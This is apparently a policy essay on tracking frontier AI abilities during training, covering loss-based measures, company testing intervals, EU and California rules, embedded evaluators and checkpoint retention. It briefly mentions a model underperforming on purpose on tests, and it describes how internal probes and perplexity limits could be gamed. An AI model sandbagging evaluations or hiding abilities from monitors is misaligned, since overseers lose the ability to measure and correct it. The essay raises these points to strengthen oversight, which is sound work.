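Loss is more useful when it is measured on a more specific text. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or other specialised texts during training, when ordinary benchmarks may not yet work. The ability in the earlier example mattered for one token in 100,000 and lowered the average loss by 0.00002 nats. In a text where it matters for one token in 100, the same improvement would lower the loss by 0.02 nats, which is easy to measure. But someone has to suspect the ability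 first in order to choose the right text.

A sensible company would continuously run the measures that need few resources and use the more intensive tests when a result departs from the trend. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to build live dashboards for this, though the practice isn't established. Unexpectedly low scores should be investigated too, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. But an ability hidden inside the network may not affect any of the routine measures, in which case the company would never run the intensive tests. The company should therefore run some of them on a fixed schedule, whatever the dashboard shows.

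Of the six, only records of internal use show how unreleased models affect a company's work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Collecting such evidence takes effort; METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work.

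The records also come late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing for Anthropic's share sale. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. That is the right way to use a forecast when the evidence lags, but Zinner points out that the public can't see enough of the forecast to judge it.

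### How the companies' testing intervals changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each started with a fixed testing interval measured in effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as extra computing power.

| Company | Original interval | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase, and every three months (2023) | A risk report every three to six months (2026) |
| OpenAI | Every twofold increase (2023) | Before any deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold (2025) |
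| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | "Regularly", with an alert level below the danger level (2025) |

Google DeepMind's alert level is meant to show that a model might become dangerous before the next round of tests. It is based on the same reasoning as the safety margin formula but has no published number.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would raise an alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. Its current policy uses ninefold growth in effective compute a year to illustrate ordinary progress. At that rate, the buffer lasts 9.8 months. If tests run every three months and a model passes the alarm level just after one, almost seven months remain to prepare when the next test catches it. At double the pace, or 81-fold growth a year, the buffer lasts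 4.9 months and leaves less than two months to prepare, too little for a safeguard that takes three.

The company struggled with these rules even at the old pace. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, reports that one round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving the elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In one area, it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not make such predictions confidently with its methods. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

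The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies on the risk reports instead. Each report covers all public models, plus any internal model that Anthropic has judged to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. The information can be 30 days old on publication and the reports are six months apart, so the latest public account may be seven months out of date just before the next one appears. At METR's pace, time horizons grow almost fourfold in seven months.

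A faster rule applies to unreleased models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that judgment, not when it finishes training the model, so an ability that its staff haven't noticed doesn't trigger the deadline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment.

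A warning also has to lead to action. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy's February version, notes that Anthropic commits to pursuing goals from its safety roadmap at the threshold for automated research, but it describes these goals as ambitious, not as hard commitments.

### What laws and voluntary agreements require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to imposing a duty to forecast. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

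The Code also applies to models during training. Signatories must run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, which they can define by training compute or stage of development, for example. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for later gains in ability and for weak elicitation. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin or the distance between trigger points, so a company could comply with a margin that is much too small for the current pace of progress.

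Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

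These powers are strong, but they mostly concern models on the market. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The preamble also describes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether the Commission could use its powers to obtain earlier checkpoints of a released model.

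A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations of training compute, so this duty can apply before training ends. The Commission then knows that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. However, the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer. A developer could therefore use one of the world's strongest models internally without the law covering it.

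Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it calls for steps similar to placing outside evaluators inside companies. The accord is voluntary, so each company can decide how much to show the evaluators.

The table summarises which rules apply before release.

| Rule | Checkpoints during training | Unreleased models |
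|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No fixed testing schedule | Yes, if Anthropic judges the risk significantly greater |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | No fixed testing schedule | Yes, for significant agents that only staff use |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Where the company thinks it appropriate | Yes, for large internal deployments at some thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, through the company's own lighter tests | Yes, if the company plans to release them in the EU |
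| European Commission's powers | Unclear | Mostly no |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, through summaries, above 10^26 operations |
| White House Accord | Only if the company shows them to evaluators | Only if the company shows them to evaluators |

In almost every row, the company runs the tests and decides what counts as a significant change. No rule in the table requires an outsider to examine checkpoints during training.

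Rules that take effect at release also become less useful when companies release less. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This may well reduce misuse, but if a company keeps training during such a pause, its internal models pull further ahead of the public ones without a release to alert regulators.

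### The case for access during training

Ordinary testing before release gives outsiders a narrow view. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and tested the model's abilities on five tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of both assessments before METR signed off on them. Tests like these can show what a nearly finished model does on chosen tasks, but not how its abilities developed or what the company expects from the next model.

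An embedded evaluator would work inside the company for longer, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them the same kind of access as its internal risk assessment teams. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says this has begun. He wants legislation to require it, along with testing, audits and limits on the speed of progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about AI's risks has come from the companies themselves.

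To see abilities forming, evaluators would need checkpoints from the training run, permission to fine-tune them, and the company's forecasts. Ideally, the company would record each forecast before training starts, with a date or loss level and a range. After a few models, the evaluators could check how often the true result fell within the range, which nobody outside the companies can do today.

In a secure review, evaluators could test a checkpoint without copying the model or its training data. They could bring their own private test, run it on the company's machines and take away only the scores. They could then tell a government whether the checkpoint had passed an agreed level without revealing how the company trained it.

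### Trade secrets and cost

Companies have good reasons to guard some of this information, especially their training methods. Even one loss curve can help rivals. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

That is a reason to limit what evaluators publish, not what they see. Anthropic's policy already makes this distinction for its most capable models. If a risk report on them has significant redactions, at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and judge whether the redactions are justified. The reviewer can publish criticisms but not confidential details. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the approval of a trust that helps oversee the company. A government seeking independent evidence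 would want a say in that choice.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at two bytes each, so 100 checkpoints of a model that size would fit on roughly ten large hard drives. Finding staff is harder, because a company with several models in training might need a full-time team and few people can do this work. Controlled trials of whether a model helps novices with dangerous tasks are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum doubts they are feasible for every model. Small developers could be exempt until their models approach the frontier.

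### When a measure becomes a limit

A company gains little by distorting a number it uses only as a private warning, but it has more to gain once that number determines whether it may train or release a model. Kaplan has described several ways to raise a model's measured loss without making the model worse.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that a limit on perplexity would need either good faith from companies or skilled auditors. The auditors would read the training algorithms and datasets, and might train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had deliberately hidden. Some cases would still be ambiguous. For example, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once because this works better, and perplexity would no longer describe those models well. Larsen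 and colleagues still favour the proposal because they expect auditors to notice blatant gaming and the rules to improve over time.

Limits on activities have the same problem. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. A company could get around the cap by relabeling that work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather have a broad definition that sometimes counts harmless work than a narrow one that misses work that speeds up AI progress.

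A limit can also make forecasting harder, even if nobody cheats. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better methods they weren't yet allowed to use. Suppose a limit holds loss steady for six months, while methods and computing power improve enough that loss would otherwise have kept falling at the 2026 pace. When the limit ends, the next model's loss could drop by 0.078 at once, more than the distance from 0.76 to 0.70. Forecasters would have no recent models in that range to learn from. Raising the limit in small steps, with tests at each one, would avoid this.

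Internal monitors could be gamed too. If a company adjusted its training until an alarm stopped, it might only have moved the information to where the probe didn't detect it. Evaluators could reduce this risk by keeping some of their probes and test texts private and changing them between models.

### What to require while monitors are immature

Regulators could not yet reasonably require any internal monitor. The best-tested monitors detect simple abilities in tiny models, and their error rates may not carry over to large ones. The Frontier Model Forum says even ordinary testing during training poses technical problems that need more research. If a law required a particular probe now, companies would probably still be maintaining it long after it stopped working.

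Requiring companies to save checkpoints makes more sense. When a model turns out to have an ability that nobody predicted, evaluators could fine-tune its checkpoints to find the earliest one that can be made to show the ability, then look for internal changes that came before it. They would also need checkpoints from models that never gained the ability, to see whether the same changes occurred there. The first few investigations would come too late to warn anyone about the models being studied, but they would provide the calibration data that researchers now lack for large models. If a company deletes its checkpoints, nobody can collect that data without repeating the training run.
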